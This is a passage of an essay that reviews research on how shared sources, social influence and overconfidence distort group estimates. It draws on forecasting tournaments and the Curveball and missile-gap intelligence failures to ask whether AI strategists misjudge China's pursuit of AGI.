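The results of two well-known experiments seem to conflict on whether people should see one another's estimates. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as the number of murders in a year. The students worked in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. Some saw the other students' answers, or the average answer, between attempts, and their estimates moved closer together. The groups' collective estimates didn't become significantly more accurate, but the students became more confident.

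In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran an online experiment in which 1,360 people estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. In decentralized networks, where everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw those neighbours' average answer, the group's average became more accurate. In centralized networks, one person was connected to everyone else, and the group moved towards that person's answer. This made the group's average more accurate when the central person's answer lay in the direction of the truth, and less accurate otherwise.

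An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a rival country is really 7 months behind, and four analysts estimate 6, 12, 14 and 16 months.

| What the analysts do | Their estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6, 12, 14, 16 | 12 |
| All move halfway to the average | 9, 12, 13, 14 | 12 |
| All but the most accurate move halfway to the average | 6, 12, 13, 14 | 11.25 |
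| All but the least accurate move halfway to the average | 9, 12, 13, 16 | 12.5 |
| All move halfway to a central analyst who said 16 | 11, 14, 15, 16 | 14 |
| All move halfway to a central analyst who said 6 | 6, 9, 10, 11 | 9 |

If all four analysts move halfway to the average, the range of their estimates halves but the average stays at 12. This is roughly what Lorenz and his colleagues saw. The truth now lies outside the range, so a senator who considers only values within the range plausible will rule out the right answer.

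Even so, the typical analyst's error has fallen from 5.5 months to 5. The average squared error of a group's members equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of their estimates. Here the average squared error falls from 25 + 14 = 39 to 25 + 3.5 = 28.5, entirely because the estimates are less spread out. Simon Farrell noted in a reply to Lorenz and his colleagues that the individual students had improved in much the same way. Exchanging estimates can therefore make each adviser more accurate without improving the group's average, which the senator can calculate herself, and the narrower spread can give her a false impression of certainty.

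The average improves only if accurate people change their answers less than others do, as when the analyst who said 6 keeps that answer. Becker and his colleagues found this pattern in their decentralized networks. The pattern may have been weaker among the Zurich students, or their groups may have been too few and too small to show a modest gain. In a centralized network, a stubborn and accurate majority matters less because the central person's answer reaches everybody.

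In a 2019 study with Ethan Porter, Becker and Centola asked factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, and showed people only the estimates of others from their own party. Both sides became more accurate, and the gap between them shrank. This is nearly the opposite of what happened in Colorado, but the Colorado groups discussed policies and tried to agree on them, while these participants exchanged only numbers. In a 2018 experiment, Douglas Guilbeault, Becker and Centola had liberals and conservatives exchange estimates based on a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice. The two sides' answers converged and became more accurate, but people learned less from each other when party logos appeared on the screen.

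### One extra vote

On many websites, readers see other people's votes on a comment before judging it themselves. A high score might mean that the comment is good, or that early votes attracted more votes. To separate these explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, altered votes at random on a news site similar to Reddit. Their experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. They gave about 4,000 comments one extra up-vote and about 2,000 one extra down-vote, and left the rest alone for comparison.

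Muchnik and colleagues found that an artificial up-vote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up and raised final scores by 25 per cent on average. Readers tended to correct artificial down-votes. The up-vote effect appeared in politics and business but not in economics or information technology, and AI strategy arguably belongs to all four. Taylor (2013), in a summary on his website titled *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a comment's score depends partly on who happened to vote first.

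Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger reported a different pattern in 2017 from another large experiment, on Reddit itself. A random up-vote raised the final scores of posts by 11 per cent on average but did not raise those of comments. Down-votes lowered the scores of both. Early votes seem to affect final scores on both sites, but readers don't reliably correct unfair down-votes.

Forums that rank posts by votes may amplify these effects. In the 2013 experiment, the site didn't order comments by popularity, so an early vote could influence readers only through the score they saw. If a forum puts high-scoring posts at the top, an early upvote also brings in more readers, some of whom will vote. LessWrong ranks posts partly by score and gives more voting power to users who have earned many votes, so a few established users who vote early could strongly influence what everyone else reads. A policy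 adviser who reads only the top posts about China would then see a selection that depends partly on who happened to vote first.

However, people sometimes vote for a well-argued post they disagree with, and LessWrong lets readers rate their agreement with a comment separately from its quality. A post can therefore score 25 per cent higher without persuading more people. The vote experiments show that popularity on a forum is a poor guide to quality, but they don't show that its users hold mistaken views.

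### Questions without an answer key

After each round, the urn players learn which urn it was, whereas AI strategy experts may never learn what Beijing intended. The players also know how reliable a ball is as evidence, that everyone has drawn one, and that each draw was independent. An adviser knows none of this about her colleagues' evidence and could easily trust them too much or too little. The percentages from these experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how many AI strategists are copying one another.

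Correlation neglect seems the most likely of these errors to carry over to AI strategy. People showed it in a simple task, even though they knew exactly how their information overlapped and earned money for accuracy. An adviser who follows a dozen newsletters has far more messages to sort through, and nobody tells her which of them share a source. But she has more than five minutes, and she can look up the sources if she thinks to.

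The benefits of exchanging estimates are harder to count on. They depend on the best-informed people changing their minds least, which is plausible when people are guessing how many sweets are in a jar. On China's intentions, the people who change their minds least may be those who have staked their careers on an answer, whether they warn of a race or deny that there is one. The average would then move towards them even if they knew no more than anyone else. AI strategists also exchange views for years rather than over a few rounds, which gives well-informed people more time to explain themselves but also gives a prominent person more time to sway everyone else.

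Researchers could test some of this on AI strategists by asking a large sample how likely the strong race claim is. Before answering, each person would be randomly assigned to see nothing, their colleagues' average answer, or that average with an accurate note that most of those colleagues relied on the same two reports. If the note made people move much less towards the average, then people who saw the average without it had probably treated their colleagues' answers as more independent than they were.

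## Studies of foreign-policy groups and of forecasters

Unlike students guessing which urn is in use, foreign-policy officials have careers at stake and views of the world to defend, and they often decide together. Researchers have run experiments on foreign-policy choices in groups, studied the records of real White House meetings, and checked the judgements of officials and volunteer forecasters against the facts.

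### Three biases that groups did not correct

In 2007 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that many familiar errors of judgement push leaders towards conflict. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups correct three of these errors.

People tend to take risks to avoid a loss. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people preferred saving 200 of 600 lives for certain to a gamble that might save everyone. When the researchers described the same outcomes as deaths, most people preferred the gamble. A leader losing a war may escalate for the same reason.

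Another bias is the intentionality bias, a readiness to assume that harm was deliberate. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a businessman who cared only about profit and knew how his plan would affect the environment. When the effect was harmful, 82 per cent said he had caused it intentionally, compared with only 23 per cent when it was beneficial.

The last is reactive devaluation, thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Ifat Maoz and colleagues reported in 2002 that Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower if they believed Palestinians had written it. An American group discussing AI could make all three errors. It might gamble to avoid losing a lead, mistake a Chinese subsidy for an attack on American firms, and dismiss a Chinese proposal for joint limits that it would have welcomed from Canada.

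Kertzer and his colleagues ran three large experiments comparing people who decided alone with groups of equals and with hierarchical groups. Neither kind of group was significantly less biased than individuals. Diverse groups showed about as much bias as more uniform ones and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Diversity helps most when people make different mistakes, so it can't do much about a mistake that nearly everybody makes.

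The groups failed to correct hawkish biases, but these results give no sign that discussion strengthened those biases the way it strengthened attitudes in the polarization experiments. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as a "panacea", and that groups may be just as likely as individuals to choose hawkish policies.

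Discussion could reduce a group's bias and still leave the group as biased as its members, because voting alone can add to the bias. Suppose 60 per cent of people would gamble when a choice looks like a loss and 40 per cent when it looks like a gain, a difference of 20 points. If groups of five decide by majority vote without discussion, 68 per cent of them will gamble in the first case and 32 per cent in the second, so the difference nearly doubles. Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer worked through many such cases in 1996 and found that groups could be more or less biased than their members, depending on the size of the group, the strength of the bias and how the group decides.

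### Who is in the room, and who talks

In real governments, a leader chooses after hearing advisers. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, collected the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They asked whether it matters how hawkish the advisers are, meaning how readily they see force as useful and right.

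Most of the 1,134 people in the records never took a survey on their foreign-policy views, so the researchers estimated those views. They used Cold War surveys of other members of the foreign-policy elite, which included fifteen relevant questions, such as whether the American effort in Vietnam had been too limited. They fitted a statistical model to predict the answers from party, education, military service and other biographical facts, then applied it to the people in the meetings. These estimates are rough, since officials with similar careers can hold very different views.

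The meetings seem to have involved real argument. In a sample of 258 meetings, 64 per cent contained some debate, and about one in three of the presidents' remarks asked for advice or information. Advisers also tended to give advice in line with their views. Those at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than those at the 20th.

To measure the advice a president heard, Jost and colleagues weighted each adviser's hawkishness by how often he or she spoke. Suppose one adviser scores 0.8 for hawkishness and four others score 0.5. If all speak equally, the meeting scores 0.56. If the most hawkish adviser does half the talking, it scores 0.65. The expected number of hostile decisions towards an adversary was 0.14 for the least hawkish meetings and 0.42 for the most hawkish. The president's own hawkishness made no clear difference, but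 this finding is weak because the data cover only eight presidents.

A president who had already decided to be tough might have invited hawks to agree with him. Lyndon Johnson kept his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. The researchers therefore compared meetings under the same president and accounted for the topic. They also looked at the most senior officials month by month, regardless of who was invited to which meetings. The United States got into more military disputes in months when those officials were more hawkish. Hawkishness also varied much more within administrations than between them, so presidents didn't mostly hire people like themselves. These checks make it less likely that presidents were choosing the advice they wanted, but the study is observational and can't rule that out.

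The study's findings could hold even if advisers never changed one another's minds. Like the think tank that hires worried people, a president can change the advice he hears just by changing his advisers. The study also doesn't show that hawks were wrong, because it measures only the number of hostile decisions, not their merit.

Besides social influence and good evidence, advisers may agree because they share expectations about how rivals behave. Jost and his colleagues cite research finding that hawks and doves perceive the same situation differently, and that hawks still saw as much danger in the world after the Berlin Wall fell as before. Two advisers who have never met, and who have read different things, might therefore agree that China is racing because both expect rivals to race, or that the race is a myth because both expect rivals to be misunderstood. Their views would be independent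 of each other but not very sensitive to evidence.

### Officials who are surer than they should be

People may already be overconfident before discussion begins. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Almost three quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. They were attending advanced courses at four institutions. In most classes over 90 per cent took part, so few officials opted out of a test that might reflect badly on them.

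In each survey, officials estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance, it was true 58 per cent of the time. Even when they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities they gave and the outcomes, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A lower score is better. Giving 75 per cent to a true statement scores 0.25², or 0.0625, and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68 per cent of them scored worse than 0.25. They had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often.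 But 96 per cent of them would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain.

This matters for the senator even if her advisers never talk to one another. Suppose she starts from even odds on a question, and three advisers who have worked on it separately each tell her they are 90 per cent sure the answer is yes. If she takes them at their word, she multiplies the odds by 9 three times and gets 729 to 1, or 99.9 per cent. But if, like these officials, they are right only 58 per cent of the time when they say 90, each answer should multiply the odds by only about 1.4, which brings her to 72 per cent. Her confidence should be lower still if the three had also read the same report.

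The officials also found it easier to believe a statement than to doubt it. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. Both can't be true, so the two groups' average answers should add up to no more than 100 per cent. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110 per cent, and it exceeded 100 per cent for 244 of them.

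The wording of a question could therefore bias a discussion about China before it starts. A panel asked whether Beijing is racing to AGI may end up giving the strong race claim a higher probability than a panel asked whether Beijing mainly wants AI for its factories. A workshop organizer could easily test this by giving half of the participants one question and half the other.

Friedman's survey measured individuals' quick reactions, and the officials weren't allowed to look anything up. He found about as much overconfidence among online workers who took one of the same surveys, and less among volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study of the 2010s.

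| Probability people gave | True, officials | True, online workers | True, Good Judgment volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The volunteers answered different questions, so better judgement may not explain the whole gap. Officials' work may also be better than their first reactions when they do it slowly and under review. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who checked 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found them underconfident. Friedman's results don't establish how groups behave, and he notes that other research has found that discussion can reduce or worsen individual errors.

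Friedman somewhat reduced officials' overconfidence by giving a randomly chosen group about two minutes' reading on how overconfident earlier classes had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who didn't see the reading (lower scores are better), almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. The officials took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

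### Teams that beat individuals

The Good Judgment Project is the best evidence that discussion can make political judgement better. It competed in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections, ceasefires and currency movements, and the organizers scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known. Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams that discussed the questions online, and reported in a 2014 article on the first two years that the teams were more accurate. In their book *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock, who led the project with Mellers, and Dan Gardner put the teams' advantage at 23 per cent in the first year.

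Short training in probability also helped, as did putting the most accurate forecasters, who became known as superforecasters, together in elite teams. Elite teams may do well simply because their members are good, so in 2019 Michael Horowitz and colleagues tested whether teamwork itself helps. They compared people who just qualified for an elite team with people who just missed, since the two groups should be about equally skilled. They found that teamwork improved accuracy and that more cooperative teams did better than less cooperative ones.

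The project also offers a way to decide how extreme a group ought to be. When many people each hold a different piece of the evidence, the average of their probabilities is too timid, because each of them is allowing for what they don't know. The researchers therefore pushed the average away from 50 per cent, which they called extremizing. One formula replaces an average p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1−p)ᵃ),

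where a is greater than 1. With a at 2, an average of 70 per cent becomes 84. This made the forecasts of large crowds more accurate. Tetlock and Gardner report that it did little for teams of superforecasters, who had already shared most of what they knew. As with the five analysts and their ten arguments, a more extreme view is justified only to the extent that the members really know different things. The forecasters could find the right value of a because they had hundreds of outcomes to check it against. AI strategists who become surer after a conference have no such check.

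Several conditions might explain why these teams improved when the groups in the hawkish-bias experiments did not. The forecasters worked together for months on questions with definite answers. They saw their scores and could learn from them, and they competed on accuracy alone, without a boss to please or a policy to defend. Each member also gave a separate probability, so dissenters never had to sign a joint statement. But every forecaster in the tournament faced scored questions, so the tournament can't show how well the teams would have done without them.

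One condition that is easy to copy is having everyone write down a probability and their main reasons before a discussion, without seeing anyone else's. The group then looks at all the answers at once, talks, and answers privately again. A junior colleague who thinks the probability is 30 per cent commits to that answer before learning that the most senior person thinks it is 80. If her reason is a provincial budget that nobody else has read, the chair can see that and ask her about it. The two sets of answers also record how far people moved, which matters because people remember their earlier views badly.

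Private estimates can still all rest on one essay, however. It helps to ask for the source of each reason as well.

### Long arguments about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tried to bring experts and superforecasters closer to agreement on the largest risks to humanity. Its tournament ran from June to October with 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half experts. Participants first made private forecasts, then discussed the questions with others from their own group, and later in mixed teams, where the organizers encouraged them to persuade one another.

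The AI experts and superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Discussion therefore doesn't always produce agreement. Both groups had spent months reading each other's arguments and forecasts, which should have closed the gap if either had been ready to copy the other. Each group could still have got its view from its own circle in the first place, and then given little weight to outsiders. Participants also knew that nobody could score the answers about 2100 for decades, so they couldn't learn from being wrong.

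On shorter-term questions whose outcomes are now known, both groups underestimated AI progress. The tournament asked whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. The median superforecaster gave this a 2.3 per cent chance, and the median AI expert gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

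The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI was defined as AI that outperforms a very good professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming it comes by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In another 2026 report, the institute judged from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

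So a group of experts can react too little to the evidence as well as too much. This doesn't show why, because forecasters who stay near a respectable median to protect their reputations would react too slowly to surprising progress, but so would people who each independently extrapolated from slower years. People who underestimate AI don't necessarily underestimate China, but the two errors could be linked. An analyst who thinks AGI is 25 years away will find it hard to imagine Chinese leaders racing to build it first, and if she is wrong about the date, she may misjudge how urgent AGI seems to them.

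### Scoring forecasts about China

Scored forecasts could show whether discussion makes AI strategy experts move their estimates too far. Suppose that before a conference they give an average 60 per cent chance to each of several claims of the form "a Chinese company will do this by that date", and afterwards 80 per cent. The share of these events that happen would indicate whether the experts learned something or merely encouraged each other.

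| Share of events that happened | Brier score at 60% | Brier score at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.10 |

If nine in ten of the events happen, the conference made its guests much better forecasters and the shift was justified, but if only half happen, it made them worse. The same test could be applied to sceptics who shifted from 40 to 20 per cent. The questions would have to be fairly independent, because a single surprise such as a new chip ban could decide a dozen of them.

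Questions about the performance of Chinese models mostly test the weak race claim. To test the strong one, forecasters need questions about events that are much more likely if the state is making an all-out effort, such as Beijing placing the leading companies' chips under one national AGI project by the end of next year. Suppose everyone agrees that this has a 30 per cent chance of happening if the strong claim is true and a 5 per cent chance if it is false. Someone who thinks the strong claim is 80 per cent likely to be true should then forecast 25 per cent for the project, and someone who thinks it is 20 per cent likely should forecast 10 per cent. An expert who tells audiences that the race is certain but forecasts 6 per cent either doesn't believe the claim or hasn't thought about what it implies.

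By accepting these forecasts, both sides also commit to changing their minds. If the project appears, the sceptic should rise from 20 per cent to 60. If it doesn't, the believer should drop only slightly, from 80 per cent to about 75. But if five separate signs of this strength all fail to appear, she should fall to about 46. People may disagree about the 30 and 5 per cent estimates, and they would do well to settle them before the deadline.

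In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology launched Foretell, a site where volunteers forecast measurable trends in technology and security, including tensions between the United States and China. Researchers can use such sites to score a crowd's forecasts, but to detect overshoot they would also need to record what the same strategists believed before and after talking to one another. No well-known study has yet done this for claims about China's AI programme.

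## Intelligence cases in which the truth later came out

After inspectors or satellites counted a rival's weapons, governments have occasionally learned how wrong their shared estimate was. Two American cases are Iraq's supposed mobile germ laboratories and the missile gap of 1957 to 1961. Declassified papers on both show who relied on whom and who objected.

### A hundred reports from one man

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They did so in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgement. In earlier estimates they had said only that Iraq could have such weapons. They changed their minds largely because of an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched the country after the invasion, he had described seven mobile units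 for making biological agents, three of them already in production. The group found no evidence that any had existed.

Two official inquiries traced what went wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004, and a presidential commission headed by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005.

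Germany's intelligence service questioned Curveball and refused to let the Americans do so. It gave its notes to a branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) then used these reports in papers for senior officials. The Defense branch told the commission that it was merely a "conduit" and that judging Curveball was the analysts' job. The analysts mainly checked whether the machines he described were technically plausible, which couldn't establish whether he had ever seen one.

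The 2002 estimate attributed its claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Three sources besides Curveball had each supplied a single report. One took back his story in 2003. Another came from an exile group, the Iraqi National Congress. The Defense branch had announced in May 2002 that this source was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and analysts were using it again within months.

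Curveball also affected judgements on matters he hadn't reported on. Analysts of Iraq's chemical weapons had been moving towards the view that there wasn't much of a programme. One of them told the commission that Curveball's biological reports "pushed" them the other way, since a government hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Someone who read both findings could easily have taken them for separate warnings. The commission thought something similar had happened between countries, and that Western agencies seemed unanimous about Iraq partly because they had exchanged reports, and even analysis, without saying where the information came from.

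Satellite photographs misled the chemical analysts too. The United States more than doubled its coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites from 2001 through 2002. The analysts didn't know how much the coverage had grown, so they concluded that activity at the sites had increased, when they may only have been seeing more pictures.

### Where the doubts stopped

People voiced doubts about Curveball for almost three years before the war. In May 2000 an American official who met him noticed he had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path his mobile units supposedly used. CIA analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 a foreign service wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators,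 though it was inclined to believe much of what he said.

The bluntest warning came over lunch that autumn. According to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling Curveball told him that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny this if asked, to avoid embarrassment. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed the CIA had other sources.

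On 19 December one of his officers argued with the CIA's specialist on Iraqi biological weapons. The officer said that nobody had properly vetted Curveball, and that the supposed corroboration proved only that Curveball had been to the places he described. The specialist replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate. An assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, had called the meeting. The assistant regarded the specialist as the "master" of the case and played down the officer's doubts in his summary.

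Accounts of what happened next conflict. The division chief says he warned McLaughlin in person and later told the CIA's director, George Tenet, that the reporting had problems. McLaughlin remembers no such meeting, and Tenet says they never discussed Curveball. One CIA official wrote to a doubting colleague that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning", but the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability* found no evidence that anybody gave that warning. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell, who had not heard about the doubts, described the laboratories to the United Nations Security Council, relying mainly on Curveball.

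After the invasion, investigators found that Curveball had lost his government job in 1995, the year he said his office had started the secret programme. They also found that he had been abroad in 1998, the year he claimed to have been present at a fatal accident during a production run. The CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004. He couldn't explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports. Five German officials later told Drogin and Goetz that they had warned the Americans, and that Curveball had never claimed to have seen anyone produce germ weapons. That second statement is hard to reconcile with his story of the accident, and by then the Germans had reputations to protect.

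### Why the Iraq estimate failed

The inquiries strongly support shared sources as an explanation, but mainly for the confidence of people at a distance from the evidence. The CIA's biological weapons specialists knew that nearly all of it came from one man. Others, like the division chief, assumed there was other evidence.

The specialists had a different reason for believing him. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but Iraq later admitted to 30,165 litres. Because they had missed so much, analysts afterwards expected Iraq to hide weapons, and when searches found none, they concluded that the weapons were well hidden.

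One engineer mattered so much because there was little other information. After United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the CIA had no dedicated spies of its own reporting on Iraqi weapons programmes. But a lack of information should make people unsure, so it can't explain the "high confidence".

Reputational pressure is harder to establish. The commission found that no analyst had changed a judgement because of political pressure, but it relied heavily on the analysts' own accounts, and people are poor at identifying what shaped their opinions. An Energy Department analyst told the commission that his department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the war, two analysts who pressed the CIA's weapons centre to correct its assessments had to leave the centre. But in a survey in April 2004, 17 per cent of the centre's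 analysts said that managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23 per cent across the CIA's analytical branch. If pressure to conform was no worse there than elsewhere, it doesn't explain why this particular estimate went wrong.

Institutional interests are clearest in how slowly the CIA admitted its mistake. By October 2003, some of its analysts in Iraq had reported that Curveball's account was "all false". Their managers worried about how a reversal would look, and by March 2005 the weapons centre still hadn't published a new assessment of Iraq's biological programme.

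The Vindicator's *Senate report* quotes the Senate committee blaming a "group think" dynamic. The term fits poorly in Janis's sense, since the CIA officers weren't a close-knit group keeping quiet about their doubts. They argued heatedly, but Powell wasn't told about the argument. The committee has better evidence against the view that analysts simply followed good evidence. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports that the committee found the main weapons judgements overstated or unsupported by the prewar intelligence. Its staff interviewed more than 200 people and tried to set aside postwar discoveries until they had finished assessing that intelligence, though they couldn't forget what had been discovered.

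### Hundreds of missiles, then four

The missile gap began with real Soviet successes. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American agencies wrote that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis. They thought the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which reproduces a 1968 paper by the agency's Howard Stoertz. By February 1959 the CIA (1959) put the date at 1962, or possibly 1961.

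In February 1960 the agencies began to forecast launchers instead of missiles. They expected the Soviets to have 140 to 200 in the middle of 1961. The true number was four. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, compare successive estimates with the numbers that analysts worked out later. The forecasts for mid-1963, when the Soviets had 91 launchers, were also far too high:

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
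|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | Low end of main estimate |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |

The estimates were secret, but both defenders and critics of the government drew on them in public. Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy testified in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Air Force generals said that a Soviet attack could destroy the forces America would need to retaliate, and senators including John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson often backed them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the alarm by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June.

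US intelligence agencies quickly corrected their estimates of the Soviet missile force. American satellites took their first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by the following summer the pictures were good enough to identify launch sites. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted people to believe in a huge missile force that hardly existed. The agencies estimated in June that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers, then cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 in September.

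### Thirty-six dissents

Herding is hard to find in the missile estimates. Stoertz writes in his CIA paper that the agencies shared all their evidence and that any of them could dissent. The August 1960 estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes.

Parkinson and Potter say that these footnotes served the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force's bomber bases were the likely targets of a Soviet first strike, so a large threat probably helped it argue for more money. It also kept a list of suspected launch sites to itself until a joint committee demanded it in writing. Still, the Air Force may have sincerely believed its argument that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority. Its interests also can't explain the whole error, because the Army and Navy favoured lower figures, and even their August 1960 figures were more than double the number the Soviets eventually had.

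Parkinson and Potter, who wrote their history for the CIA, blame an "information gap". The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". Neither attributes the error to herding. Both accounts come from the agency that made the mistake, and it is easier for an agency to admit that it lacked satellites than that it used poor judgement. But a draft note that Sherman Kent dictated in February 1961 supports them. Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, called the evidence on missile production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat was too important to leave them out.

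The estimates were consistently high mainly because analysts saw the Soviets repeatedly testing their first ICBM and assumed they would deploy it widely. A lack of information alone should have made the estimates vague. Stoertz says analysts later concluded that the Soviets had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles while they developed better ones. The agencies could all have made this mistake without copying one another.

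Analysts also decided that failing to find launch sites didn't mean there were none. By April 1960 they had examined about 95 possible locations, and the only one they could confirm was a known test range. The more likely they were to find a site if one existed, the more this should have changed their minds. Suppose they first thought a large programme and a small one were equally likely. If they had a 60 per cent chance of confirming another site under a large programme and a 10 per cent chance under a small one, failing to confirm one should reduce the probability of a large programme from 50 to 31 per cent. If those chances were 10 and 2 per cent, the probability should fall only to 48 per cent.

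American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the chance of finding a missile site may have been low. But Roland Inlow, one of the CIA's leading analysts on the problem, calculated that a force of 500 missiles could require up to 500,000 construction workers. So many people would have been hard to hide, even in the Soviet Union.

There are some signs that the estimators changed their forecasts slowly to protect their reputations. Stoertz says that after 1957 they intended to revise their figures gradually. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by July 1959, but when it met that August there had been only 15. The agencies dropped the idea of a crash programme but still forecast hundreds of launchers. In January 1960 senators sharply questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, about why the agencies had changed how they measured the threat.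 Parkinson and Potter say that the senators' scepticism influenced the next several estimates. But the estimators may have moved slowly only because they distrusted a single year's evidence.

### Choosing only the failures

Both cases became famous because the estimates were wrong, so they make agreement look more dangerous than it usually is. Presidents don't appoint commissions to study correct estimates. Suppose agencies agree on 100 estimates and 20 turn out to be wrong. An investigator who studies only those 20 finds that 15 depended on a shared source, and naturally blames the source. But if 60 of the 80 correct estimates also depended on a shared source, the proportion is three quarters in both groups, and sharing a source made no difference to accuracy.

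Officials agreed about Sputnik and were right. The launch shocked the American public, but Ryan and Keeley point out in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that the intelligence agencies, the military and the White House all knew a Soviet satellite would probably reach orbit by the end of 1957.

The two cases can show how one man's story comes to look like many people's, or how a service's interests shape its numbers, but not how often either happens. Both cases were also about things that could eventually be counted, whereas much of the dispute about China is about its leaders' intentions.

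Analysts also sometimes underestimate threats. Before 1991 they underestimated Iraq's biological agents by a factor of at least 30, an error nearly as large as that in the missile-gap forecast for mid-1961. Someone who had studied only the missile gap would have advised them in 1990 to be less alarmed about Iraq, which would have made the error worse. In 2002 analysts believed Curveball partly because they remembered having underestimated Iraq before 1991.

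## Surveys and text studies of AI strategists and China experts

Investigators could trace the claim that Iraq had germ laboratories back to the informant Curveball because intelligence agencies record who reported what. AI strategy experts keep no such records, so finding out where their views come from means asking them or studying what they publish. The few studies that have done this mostly cover when AGI will arrive or how threatening China's building projects abroad are, and hardly address whether China is racing to AGI.

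### Ten people behind everyone's dates

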